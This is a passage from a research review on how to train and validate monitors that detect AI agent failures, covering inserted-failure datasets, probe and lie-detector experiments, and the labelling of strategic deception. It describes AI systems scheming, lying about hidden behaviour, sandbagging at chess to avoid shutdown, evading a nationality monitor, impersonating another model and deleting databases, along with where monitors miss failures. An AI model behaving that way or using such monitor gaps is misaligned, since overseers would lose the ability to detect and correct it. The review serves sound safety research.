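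A filter with extra information can still skew which failures remain in the data. STRIDE's filter also rated how serious the misbehaviour was, and the team kept only trajectories with perfect ratings on every criterion. This removed milder misbehaviour even when the filter recognised it. The team also removed trajectories that mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, because monitors might refuse to read them, so any failures specific to those subjects are missing.

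### Inserting failures into real trajectories

Some teams insert failures into recorded sessions by having an agent carry them out. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model picks one of 13 risk templates, such as deleting a file, adapts it to the recorded session and chooses a step where the agent might plausibly go wrong. An agent then carries out the harmful goal as a separate task, and the team inserts its actions into the recorded session at that step. People check every result. The inserted actions and their effects are real, but the later steps come from a session in which the failure never happened.

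Apollo Research instead has a language model edit failures into the records of sessions, without running anything. The sessions come from production use and public datasets. The failures come from a library of more than 40 detailed descriptions, based on both real incidents and theoretical concerns. An advantage is that the original session can serve as a harmless comparison for the edited one. But a monitor could learn to recognise the editing instead of the failure. Having the same model make harmless edits to other sessions would help prevent this.

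An inserted failure also needs a new label. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed an action or tool result in recorded runs of AI teams and let the runs continue. Of the continuations from runs that had originally failed, 85.7% succeeded, so the old label was wrong for most of them. This is less of a problem for Apollo Research's labels, which depend mainly on what the agent did. But if nobody runs the inserted command, the editing model can only predict what the command would have destroyed.

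### Apollo Research's calibration study

In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* tested 16 models on 2,904 trajectories with inserted failures. The failures were of five types: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and other safety and security problems. Each model received a scoring guide for the relevant type and rated severity from 1 to 10.

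Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single model, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference labels. Averaging its scores with those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to 0.92, although Apollo Research chose the combination using the same data. Combining models from different providers helps because related models make similar errors. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than either did with the reference labels.

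Models with similar rankings can still flag different trajectories. In one case, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to production data. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 rated it 7, Opus 4.8 rated it 5, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it only 2, so a company that reviewed everything rated 7 or higher would have caught it only with GPT-5.5.

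The reference labels also came from language models, through a longer, multi-stage process. These models were told what had been inserted, which makes labelling easier, as it does for Storf and colleagues' filters. Apollo Research adjusted the process until it matched the team's own judgement in 99 of 100 cases. But a model still scores well by matching other models' labels, so an error they all share won't lower its score.

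A follow-up, Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), found that removing the scoring guide from the prompt increased the average error by 0.084 points but hardly changed the ranking of trajectories. Some increase was to be expected, because the labelling process had used the same guide. Rankings therefore seem less sensitive to the labelling than exact scores, and are probably a safer basis for comparing monitors.

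The calibration study doesn't report recall or false positive rates, and each model's prompt named the failure type to look for. A company monitoring for many types would have to run a separate check for each or use a broader prompt, which the study didn't test. At the study's prices, checking 10 million trajectories for each failure type would cost about $400,000 with Gemini 3 Flash and $8.9 million with the three-model combination.

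The study also has few examples of the most severe failures, because they are hard to insert plausibly. Only 45 of the 2,904 trajectories had a severity of 10, meaning catastrophic, irreversible harm. Even if a monitor flagged all 45 and they were independent, this would only show with 95% confidence that its recall on such failures exceeds about 94%. The bound for any single failure type would be lower, since the 45 are divided among several types.

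### Hard variants of recorded trajectories

Zhang and colleagues avoid writing new failures altogether. Dream2Discern, which they published in October 2026, trains a monitor to predict partway through a run whether it will fail, and it makes the recorded examples harder by altering the monitor itself. Let L(Θ, V) be the monitor's average loss on a batch of partial trajectories, where Θ stands for its trainable parameters and V for a small temporary change to some of its internal weights. Each round of training has two steps:

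1. Hold Θ fixed and find a small V that increases the loss.
2. Hold V fixed and adjust Θ to reduce the loss.

The trajectories and their labels stay the same, but the altered weights change how the monitor represents them, which makes them harder to classify. For small changes, the loss in the second step is approximately L(Θ, 0) + ρg, where ρ is the size of the change and g is how steeply the loss can rise. Training therefore favours monitors whose predictions don't depend on fragile internal details. In use, the monitor runs without V.

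The table shows AUROC for monitors with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. AFTraj-2K contains runs of agent teams on mathematics, coding and tool use, while StepShield covers safety incidents. The StepShield test incidents came from templates that weren't in the training data.

| Test set | Parameters | No internal changes | Random changes | Changes that raise the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTraj-2K | 4 billion | 0.950 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
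| AFTraj-2K | 8 billion | 0.937 | 0.946 | 0.962 |
| StepShield | 4 billion | 0.898 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| StepShield | 8 billion | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

The method had the highest AUROC in all four comparisons, but two of its gains over ordinary training were under 0.01. Repeated training runs typically differed by about 0.005, so those two gains could be due to chance. The monitors are also far from ready for rare failures, because catching 95% of failures meant flagging 32% to 53% of successful runs. On StepShield, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.956 without special training.

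The hard variants exist only inside the monitor, so nobody can read them or use them to validate another monitor. They can help a developer make better use of existing failures, but they can't expose the monitor to a failure mode missing from the recorded trajectories.

### Is the supply of data unlimited?

Apollo Research describes the data for monitoring as "near-unlimited" and hopes to turn $10 million to $100 million of spending into extremely good monitors for coding agents. The claim about volume is plausible, because companies record new sessions every day and an editing model could insert any of the 40 or more failure types into many of them. The labels are also reliable where a script can check the outcome, although Apollo Research says existing test environments aren't yet scalable enough.

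More examples don't necessarily add new kinds of failure. STRIDE's roughly 500 scheming trajectories cover 73 misaligned goals, or about seven trajectories per goal. A thousand times as many would provide about 7,000 per goal, but still only 73 goals. For prompted monitors, more trajectories may not help even with those goals. In a preliminary study, Storf and colleagues found that the ranking of prompts changed little beyond about 1,000 trajectories.

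*AutoMonitor-Bench* has a training set of 153,581 examples, mostly of misbehaviour that is easy to produce. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on all of them improved its detection of safety violations. But it didn't teach the model to recognise a different kind of misbehaviour, specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task instead of solving it. Qwen3-4B missed 49% of unfamiliar cases of specification gaming before the training and 70% after. Some of this increase may come from a stricter threshold, since the false alarm rate generally fell as well.

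A long list of failure types can also hide gaps within each type. Apollo Research sorts failures mainly by the harm they do, so its "undesirable deletions" would include the deletion of both the PocketOS database and the files behind Windows junctions. An editing model that always inserts an obvious delete command will cover only one of the two, however many examples it produces.

To widen its coverage, Apollo Research adds new incidents to the library. It also wants to train many attacking models to look for misbehaviour that the current monitor misses, then retrain the monitor on what they find. These models could discover failures that aren't on any list, but they are best suited to finding deliberate misbehaviour. The agent that mishandled Windows junctions wasn't trying to get past a monitor, and a model trained to do so has little reason to make the same mistake.

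## Experiments on how many failures a monitor needs and whether they transfer

Harmless runs are plentiful, so a developer with only a handful of real failures can still train a monitor on thousands of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how much the extra harmless examples help activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One task was to recognise spam emails, and the other was to recognise dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave under pressure. They trained each probe on a few positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) and either an equal number of negative examples or a large fixed number (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

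With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall rose by about 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for honesty. King and Zeng's variance formula, 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives, may explain these gains. With 5 positives, going from 5 negatives to 1,750 halves the variance, to about what 10 of each would give. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference to AUROC.

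These averages cover the five probe designs that scored highest on the test, and a developer with three failures couldn't know in advance which designs those would be. The benefit also transferred poorly from emails to text messages, where the extra negatives raised the spam probes' AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered their recall by 3 points.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the few real emails. Doubling the set of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails would have. Enlarging it 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, and the probes probably began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

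Both tasks are easier than detecting an agent's failure. Any language model has already learned the concept of spam, and the experiment kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly when prompted.

### How many examples each kind needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how probes improve with more training examples. The probes had to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training conversations. The tests used 14 other collections of conversations, each of a different kind. For high-stakes situations, one collection contains medical notes and another contains records of tool use. Each of the six collections for instruction-following contains one way of failing, such as refusing a harmless request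 or contradicting a document the user supplied.

Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's results:

AUROC after n examples = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

L is the starting point, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how sharply it rises. Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size because the probe has made half of its total improvement when n equals m. This is a modest standard, since a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.5 and eventually reaches 0.9 is only at 0.7 when n equals m.

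The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following. When a probe trained only on the kind of conversation it was tested on, the sizes were much closer, at 7, 7 and 11. The overall sizes differed mainly because examples from one kind of conversation could replace examples from another much better for some of these three tasks than for others. Bracketed figures in the table come from real conversations instead of generated ones.

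| What the probe looks for | Number of kinds | Mixed examples that replace one of the right kind | Share of the improvement left without the right kind | AUROC on the other kinds after training on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 1 (1.5) | 95% (95%) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Harmful replies | 4 | 2 (2.5) | 90% (76%) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Following instructions | 6 | 5 (4.7) | 67% (51%) | 0.80 (0.59) |

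An agent's failure modes probably resemble the last row most, because the kinds of instruction-following differ in what went wrong, while the kinds of high-stakes conversation differ mainly in where the text comes from. For example, a probe trained on replies that contradict a document may have learned little about unjustified refusals.

A developer can estimate the total in advance from the last column. If there are K kinds and T is the average AUROC on the other kinds, the number of mixed examples that replace one of the right kind is roughly

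R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

R is 1 if the kinds are interchangeable (T = 1) and K if training on one doesn't help with the others (T = 0.5). For a coding agent with three failure modes and a T of 0.7, R is 2.2, so if one mode needs 10 examples to reach half of the improvement, a mixed set needs about 22. The formula was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 kinds with real conversations, but for only 8 of the 13 with generated ones.

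The figures of 7 to 11 examples exclude the data used to decide when to stop training each probe. For that, Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 real, labelled conversations per task from the same sources as the test data, which a developer with ten failures would not have. However, the figures count positive and negative examples in equal numbers, so 10 examples contain only 5 failures.

More examples also can't make up for poor ones. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated ones levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. That level rose by up to 0.23 when a language model read real samples before writing the generator's instructions. A few real failures may therefore be more useful as a guide for writing new ones than as templates to copy 20 times. Ten rounds of searching for conversations that fooled the current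 probe also helped, raising AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, but didn't beat the best set of ordinary generated examples.

### More examples of the same kind of lie

Large amounts of data of one kind can make a monitor slightly worse on other kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on transcripts of four language models instructed to lie about whether a statement was true. Probes with access to one layer of the model's internal activity had an average AUROC of 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000.

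They then tested the probes on three other types of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the type in the training data and 0.67 on the new ones. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more data lowered the score on the new types by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. The drop is small, but scores on the familiar type were still rising, so a developer who tested only on that type would have missed it.

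Results were worst for lies in which a model deliberately gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the user has stated a harmful purpose. The AUROC for these lies was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. Wrong labels may explain some of this. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used a language model to check the labels in this dataset for Llama, and it disagreed with 34% of those marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. But even if all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would still score about 0.77.

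Among the new types, Llama's probes did best on one in which the model's instructions can also tell it to lie. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise a model following an instruction to deceive. The same could happen to monitors trained on agents that are assigned a misaligned goal, as in STRIDE and Gloom.

### Training on a model's own lies

A common explanation for poor transfer is that the training examples are off-policy, meaning that another model wrote them or someone forced the monitored model to produce them. On-policy failures are those the monitored model chose to produce. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) argues that a model that chooses to lie may have different internal activity from one reproducing a lie somebody else wrote.

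In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by collecting on-policy lies in 12 settings. Their dataset has about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They asked each question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and details of how each example was produced.

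The settings cover very different behaviour. In one, a chess program learns that a rating above 1,200 means permanent shutdown, and it picks a worse move than the best one it can find. In another, a model chooses a wrong answer because there is a star next to it, then gives a plausible explanation that doesn't mention the star. In others, models agree with a user's mistaken opinion, deny abilities they have, or repeat a company's false account of a product recall.

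Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and say, with a single letter, whether the assistant had lied. Each training set covered half of the lie types and had about 5,000 examples, split evenly between lies and truths. On new examples of those types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half of the types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting without fine-tuning.

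Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and combining several settings in training didn't help with new settings, so the gap remained. Transfer depended on how similar the lies looked. Detectors trained on one kind of false claim of inability also detected deliberate underperformance at chess, but those trained on factual lies did not detect lies told while playing a role.

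Detectors trained on the models' own lies still had a gap of 0.20 to 0.25. If off-policy data were the main reason for poor transfer, this training should have removed most of the gap. The result is strong evidence that on-policy data isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show that such data is useless. Testing that would require a second set of detectors trained on off-policy versions of the same lies. The data also wasn't purely on-policy, because Hopkins and colleagues added some off-policy data in the hope of improving transfer, and the models had explicit instructions to lie in some settings.

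The labels are another weakness. About 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and 46% did in a setting that tested whether models favour text presented as their own. Systematic errors in the labels could explain the result. If the labels count every change of answer as a lie, a detector can score well by spotting changes of answer, which wouldn't help it detect other lies. Random errors alone can't explain the result, because they would also have kept the detectors from reaching 0.95 on familiar types.

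Larger models often detected lies better than smaller ones when given only a prompt. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.46 to 0.80 for Gemma-3-27B, depending on the lie and the prompt. Each model seems to have judged its own lies, so the two models' scores may come from different transcripts. Some transcripts also included the instruction to lie, which makes detection trivial. Still, a developer with few failure examples should try prompting a strong model before fine-tuning a weaker one. Asking a model whether the AI in the conversation had lied worked better than asking whether it had lied itself.

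### When forced examples work

Forced examples can be useless or sufficient for training a monitor, depending on which part of the text it reads. In one small test, the model Qwen2.5-7B was instructed to end its answer with a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the question. The forced examples were ordinary answers with the same phrase pasted on the end. A probe that read the whole answer recognised the real cases perfectly without training on any of them, since it only had to detect the phrase.

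A probe that read only the first five tokens did better when trained on 5 real cases and 5 harmless ones than when trained on 5 real cases, 308 forced ones and 313 harmless ones. The start of a forced example is identical to a harmless answer, so the probe could learn nothing from the forced examples about what comes before the phrase. Failures inserted into recorded sessions of coding agents have the same problem.

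In Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), probes trained on simple forced data transferred well. The training data paired short factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive. In more realistic situations where Llama-3.3-70B responded deceptively, the best probes did about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcript. The published recall was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-playing test to 73.2%.

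Even 73.2% is good transfer from such simple data. But the probe reacted far less to ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect text about deception. It also flagged honest confessions of earlier lies. A monitor with this weakness could raise false alarms whenever a coding agent admitted a mistake.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also tested detectors on 13 models that they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. Some of these models, for example, assume that the user is a woman but deny having any idea of the user's gender. They trained the detectors in the table only on prompted lies. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing at random would score 0.5. The last column shows results for a model that was instructed to tell the lie about gender but not trained to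 do so.

| Detector | Varied prompted lies | Models trained to lie | Prompted lie about gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Apollo Research's probe failed on the lie about gender even when the lie came from a prompt, so the kind of lie alone was enough to cause the failure. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version but much worse on the trained models, which suggests that it also matters whether a lie comes from prompting or training.

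Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which was set on ordinary chat and was in the wrong place for the trained models. Apollo Research's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on those models, so it could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning.

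### Monitors trained without failures

A developer can also train a monitor only on successful runs and flag whatever looks different. Robotics researchers have several such methods, including random network distillation (RND), which trains one neural network to predict the outputs of another whose weights stay fixed, using observations from successful runs. The trained network predicts poorly on unfamiliar observations, so a large error is a warning sign. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines this signal with a measure of how uncertain the robot is about its next action, and needs only a few successful runs.

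Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) in *ReAP* compared these methods with monitors that learn from both successes and failures. SAFE reads the internal activity of the model that controls the robot. Their own monitor, ReAP, reads camera images and predicts the results of the next actions. The table shows balanced accuracy in simulation, averaged over five threshold settings from strict to lenient.

| Model controlling the robot | Share of runs that succeed | RND (successes only) | FIPER (successes only) | SAFE (better of two versions) | ReAP |
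|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 54% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| π₀ | 80% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| π₀.₅ | 48% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Fast-WAM | 67% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

FIPER matched or beat ReAP in three of the four tests without any failures in its training data. ReAP was far better in the fourth, and it usually gave earlier warnings. With OpenVLA, ReAP's first alarm came on average a third of the way through a failed run, compared with about four-fifths for FIPER. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. A late alarm is of little use if a coding agent has already deleted the database. ReAP has a different design from the other monitors, so its advantage may not come from the failures in its training data.

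These robots failed in 20% to 52% of runs, so failures were easy to collect and a false positive rate of 5% would be tolerable. The same rate would produce 500,000 false alarms over 10 million runs of a coding agent, many of them for unusual but harmless runs. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) points out that an earlier detector of this type, FAIL-Detect, doesn't distinguish harmless anomalies from real failures. The paper adds a model that uses images to classify anomalies as harmless or real failures, and reports about 17% higher accuracy on one benchmark. This second step would probably matter even more for a coding agent, because its users constantly bring new projects and tools.

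A monitor can also make the opposite error and miss a failure that looks completely normal. A routine cleanup command that deletes the wrong folder may differ from thousands of successful ones only in what the folder contained. A monitor trained without failures still needs them for validation. Successful runs are enough to set its false positive rate, but according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a guarantee about detection would also require data from failed runs.

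A robot monitor trained on failures can sometimes work with very few of them. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, had a physical robot put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. They tested each attempt with a monitor fitted on all the others, so for each of the 11 failures, the monitor had trained on the other 10. Their best version caught 8 of the 11, with one false alarm.

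The robot's other task was to stack two cups inside a third. The monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first. An operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, and the first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognise. Stopping the robot early is sensible, but it shortens the records that a monitor could learn from. Companies that halt a coding agent at the first sign of trouble could have the same problem.

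### Dividing a small set of failures

Most of these results are consistent if we separate known kinds of failure from new ones. About ten good examples of a known kind can improve a monitor a lot, and each further hundred adds less. On a new kind, the same monitor may do fairly well or no better than chance, and training it on more familiar failures doesn't reliably help. A developer who can generate only 100 examples should therefore usually prefer ten from each of ten failure modes to 100 from one.

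Validation can require more failures than training. Showing that recall on a failure mode exceeds 95% takes at least 59 failures the monitor hasn't seen, so a developer with 69 real failures could train on 10 and keep the rest for testing. With only 20, it probably still makes sense to keep most for testing and to train on manufactured failures plus a few real ones.

To estimate how a monitor will do on new failure modes, a developer can leave whole modes out of the training data, as Hopkins and colleagues did with types of lie. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* applies the same idea to false alarms. The harmless prompts that tend to trigger the probes are all unrelated to coding in the validation set and all about coding in the test set. If a monitor has 90% recall on familiar modes and 40% on left-out ones, and 20% of natural failures belong to modes that nobody has collected,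 its overall recall would be about 80%. Even that may be too high, because somebody had to think of the left-out modes, and modes nobody thought of could differ more from the training data.

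## Analysis of whether manufactured failures are labelled correctly

Developers define some failures by outcome, such as a deleted database or a crash, and others by motive, such as strategic deception, in which the system misleads someone on purpose. They can check an outcome by, for example, looking at the database after the run, but to check a motive they have to work out what the system believed and wanted.

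Live Science reported that an AI agent deleted the PocketOS database, but the agent's motive is unclear. In a written account that Gizmodo published, the agent said it was trying to "fix" mismatched credentials and had "guessed instead of verifying". According to Fortune, the Replit agent that wiped a live database wrote that it had panicked. Such confessions are weak evidence because models write them after the event and also confess to things they haven't done. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard version of Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours, such as deliberately inventing citations, that nobody had trained into it. It confessed to each on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

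Outcome labels also depend on intention, since a deletion is a failure only if the user meant to keep the data. But the developer can ask the user what they intended.

### Why motive labels are hard to trust

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack trustworthy examples of strategic deception, which the paper defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and each label is a claim about beliefs and goals. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so several combinations can explain the same behaviour.

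A learned habit can be mislabelled as a deliberate strategy. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another made decisions from the summaries. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the information, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow. A researcher could test this by telling the model that no monitor will read the summary and checking whether the wording changes.

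Role-play can also be mistaken for an intent to deceive. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, which MASK would label dishonest. But the answer also described the agent snapping to attention, as in a short story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question may have drawn Gemini's attention to the artificial setting, so its guesses don't prove that it had treated the scenario as fiction while answering.

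Many manufactured failures are ambiguous in the same way, because an agent that pursues a goal from its instructions may simply be doing what it was told. The agents in Storf and colleagues' tests had secret malicious tasks. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) used 400 scenarios to test whether agents scheme, and found that giving the agent an explicit long-term goal, such as preserving itself, increased scheming more than any other factor it varied. But some agents schemed without such a goal, so instructions can't explain every case.

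Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Hopkins and colleagues looked for lies by comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure, which assumes the pressure didn't change the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and a simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

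### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find them all useful but none sufficient. A researcher could instead look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. These are much easier to obtain, and for many simple facts a researcher can establish what the model believes by asking in different ways. Smith and colleagues reply that the same problems return, because a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may not know that the answer is wrong, and it's unclear whether a line in a role-play counts as a falsehood. Hopkins and colleagues, who saw about a quarter of their lie labels change on review, accept that a model playing a company spokesperson may believe the company's false account while in the role. They also point out that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything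 false. For example, a coding agent could delete a database and not mention it.

Labels could instead come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is usually unambiguous, and the most sophisticated deception that Smith and colleagues knew of in late 2025 relied on written reasoning. They object that every labelled example of deception would then contain such reasoning, so a monitor that only recognised written plans to deceive would get a perfect score, and the test would count deception without written reasoning as harmless. Ruan and colleagues have since found runs in which an agent's actions showed scheming but its reasoning didn't. Their labelling model, which reads both, agreed well with human reviewers, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.91. That agreement doesn't prove the labels are right about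 motive, because a person reading the same text has no better evidence of what the agent wanted.

A researcher who trains a model to misbehave knows what the training was meant to instil. But according to Smith and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning can change what a model does without changing what it believes, so the result can be another reflex. Checking whether the model holds the intended belief is as hard as checking the beliefs of a model that wasn't trained to misbehave, and harder if the training also taught the model to deny the belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of three families had checked only the models' behaviour.

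A better check is whether the belief affects the model's other behaviour. For example, Cooney and colleagues' model denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French. They acknowledge that this verification is circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that somebody can already detect, and recall on it may be higher than on lies that leave no trace in the model's other behaviour.

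Cases found in real use avoid artificial scenarios, and an agent's actions can contradict its statements in a way that a chatbot's words alone cannot. Smith and colleagues reply that real cases have even more possible explanations, and that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) concludes from transcripts on social media that some deployed systems appear to scheme, but that it's hard to be certain about any single incident. In one, an agent running the model Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then presented itself as Opus for seven hours. This could be deception, or confusion like Gemini's about Qwen. The most serious harms the paper reports, including deleted databases, may have come from misunderstood instructions.

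The remaining option is to train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises. This approach has often worked in machine learning, and a single pair of contrasting prompts can be enough to find a direction in a model's activations that steers its behaviour reasonably well. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can test whether it has worked without examples of strategic deception, though they don't predict that it will fail. A company would want evidence that the detector works before pausing a deployment because of its score. EleutherAI, a research group, noticed a related gap after a lie-detection contest. Most of the lies were about facts that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals.

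### Judging the action instead of the motive

A developer who wants to stop a coding agent from destroying data can avoid most of this labelling problem, because an agent that deletes a database while playing a villain has still deleted it. Cooney and colleagues set out this view as an argument for using lie detectors as one tool among several. On this view, the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, so a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general would still help. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that specifying what a detector should catch in current models would give a useful target that is harder to fake, though a different one from strategic deception.

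Motive still matters after a monitor flags an action. If an agent deleted a database by mistake, the developer might restrict its permissions and keep using it. Evidence that the agent had a harmful goal would give the developer reason to expect further attempts and withdraw the model. Cooney and colleagues make this argument for trying to detect beliefs, since a single dangerous action can be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to recur. This is a good reason to keep working on motive, but a monitor doesn't need to determine motive before raising an alarm.

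### Label errors when failures are rare

Even outcome labels contain errors, and when failures are rare, a very small error rate can make most of the labelled failures in a test set false. Suppose a developer labels 10 million ordinary runs with an automatic check. One run in 100,000 is a real failure, and the check finds all 100 of them. It also mislabels one harmless run in 10,000 as a failure, which adds about 1,000. About 91% of the 1,100 labelled failures are then false, and the apparent failure rate is 11 times the true one.

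Let e be the share of labelled failures that are false, here 10/11. Then

measured recall = (1 − e) × recall on real failures + e × share of mislabelled runs flagged.

The table applies this to two monitors. Monitor A rarely repeats the check's mistakes, but Monitor B usually does, perhaps because B and the check use the same language model.

| Monitor | Recall on real failures | Share of mislabelled runs flagged | Measured recall |
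|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 13% |
| B | 10% | 95% | 87% |

The developer would choose B, which misses nine in ten real failures. Labelling more runs in the same way wouldn't help, because the real and false failures would increase together.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for rare cases in a similar way. They had Claude Opus 4.6 score 183,420 posts that had passed a first screening, and 895 of them (about 0.5%) reached the threshold for a credible report. About a fifth of the 895 would be irrelevant if the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 1,000, and about four-fifths if it wrongly passed one in 250. The team told the model to be conservative and compared its scores with those of two experts on 52 selected posts. The model agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But even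 if all 52 posts had been irrelevant, the model would most likely have passed none of them at either error rate, so the comparison can't reliably distinguish the two rates.

A second check can remove many of the false labels if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the example, a person would need about 180 hours to review all 1,100 labelled failures at ten minutes each. If this person wrongly confirmed one in 100 of the 1,000 false ones, 10 would remain alongside the 100 real failures, and 91% of the labels would be right. An error rate this low is realistic for deleted data, because the reviewer can compare backups or ask the user. A second opinion on an agent's motive usually relies on the same transcript as the first, so it is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

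Manufactured test sets largely avoid the problem of rarity. With 1,000 failures and 1,000 harmless runs, a labelling error rate of one in 10,000 would leave only 0.1 harmless runs mislabelled on average. The greater danger is that the manufactured failures are mislabelled. If 34% of them are, and the measured recall is 90%, recall on the genuine failures is still at least (0.90 − 0.34)/0.66, or about 85%. But this calculation requires knowing the share of wrong labels. If every example of "strategic deception" might be role-play, the share could be as high as 100%, and the measured recall would give no lower limit for recall on genuine failures.

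### Which validation claims survive

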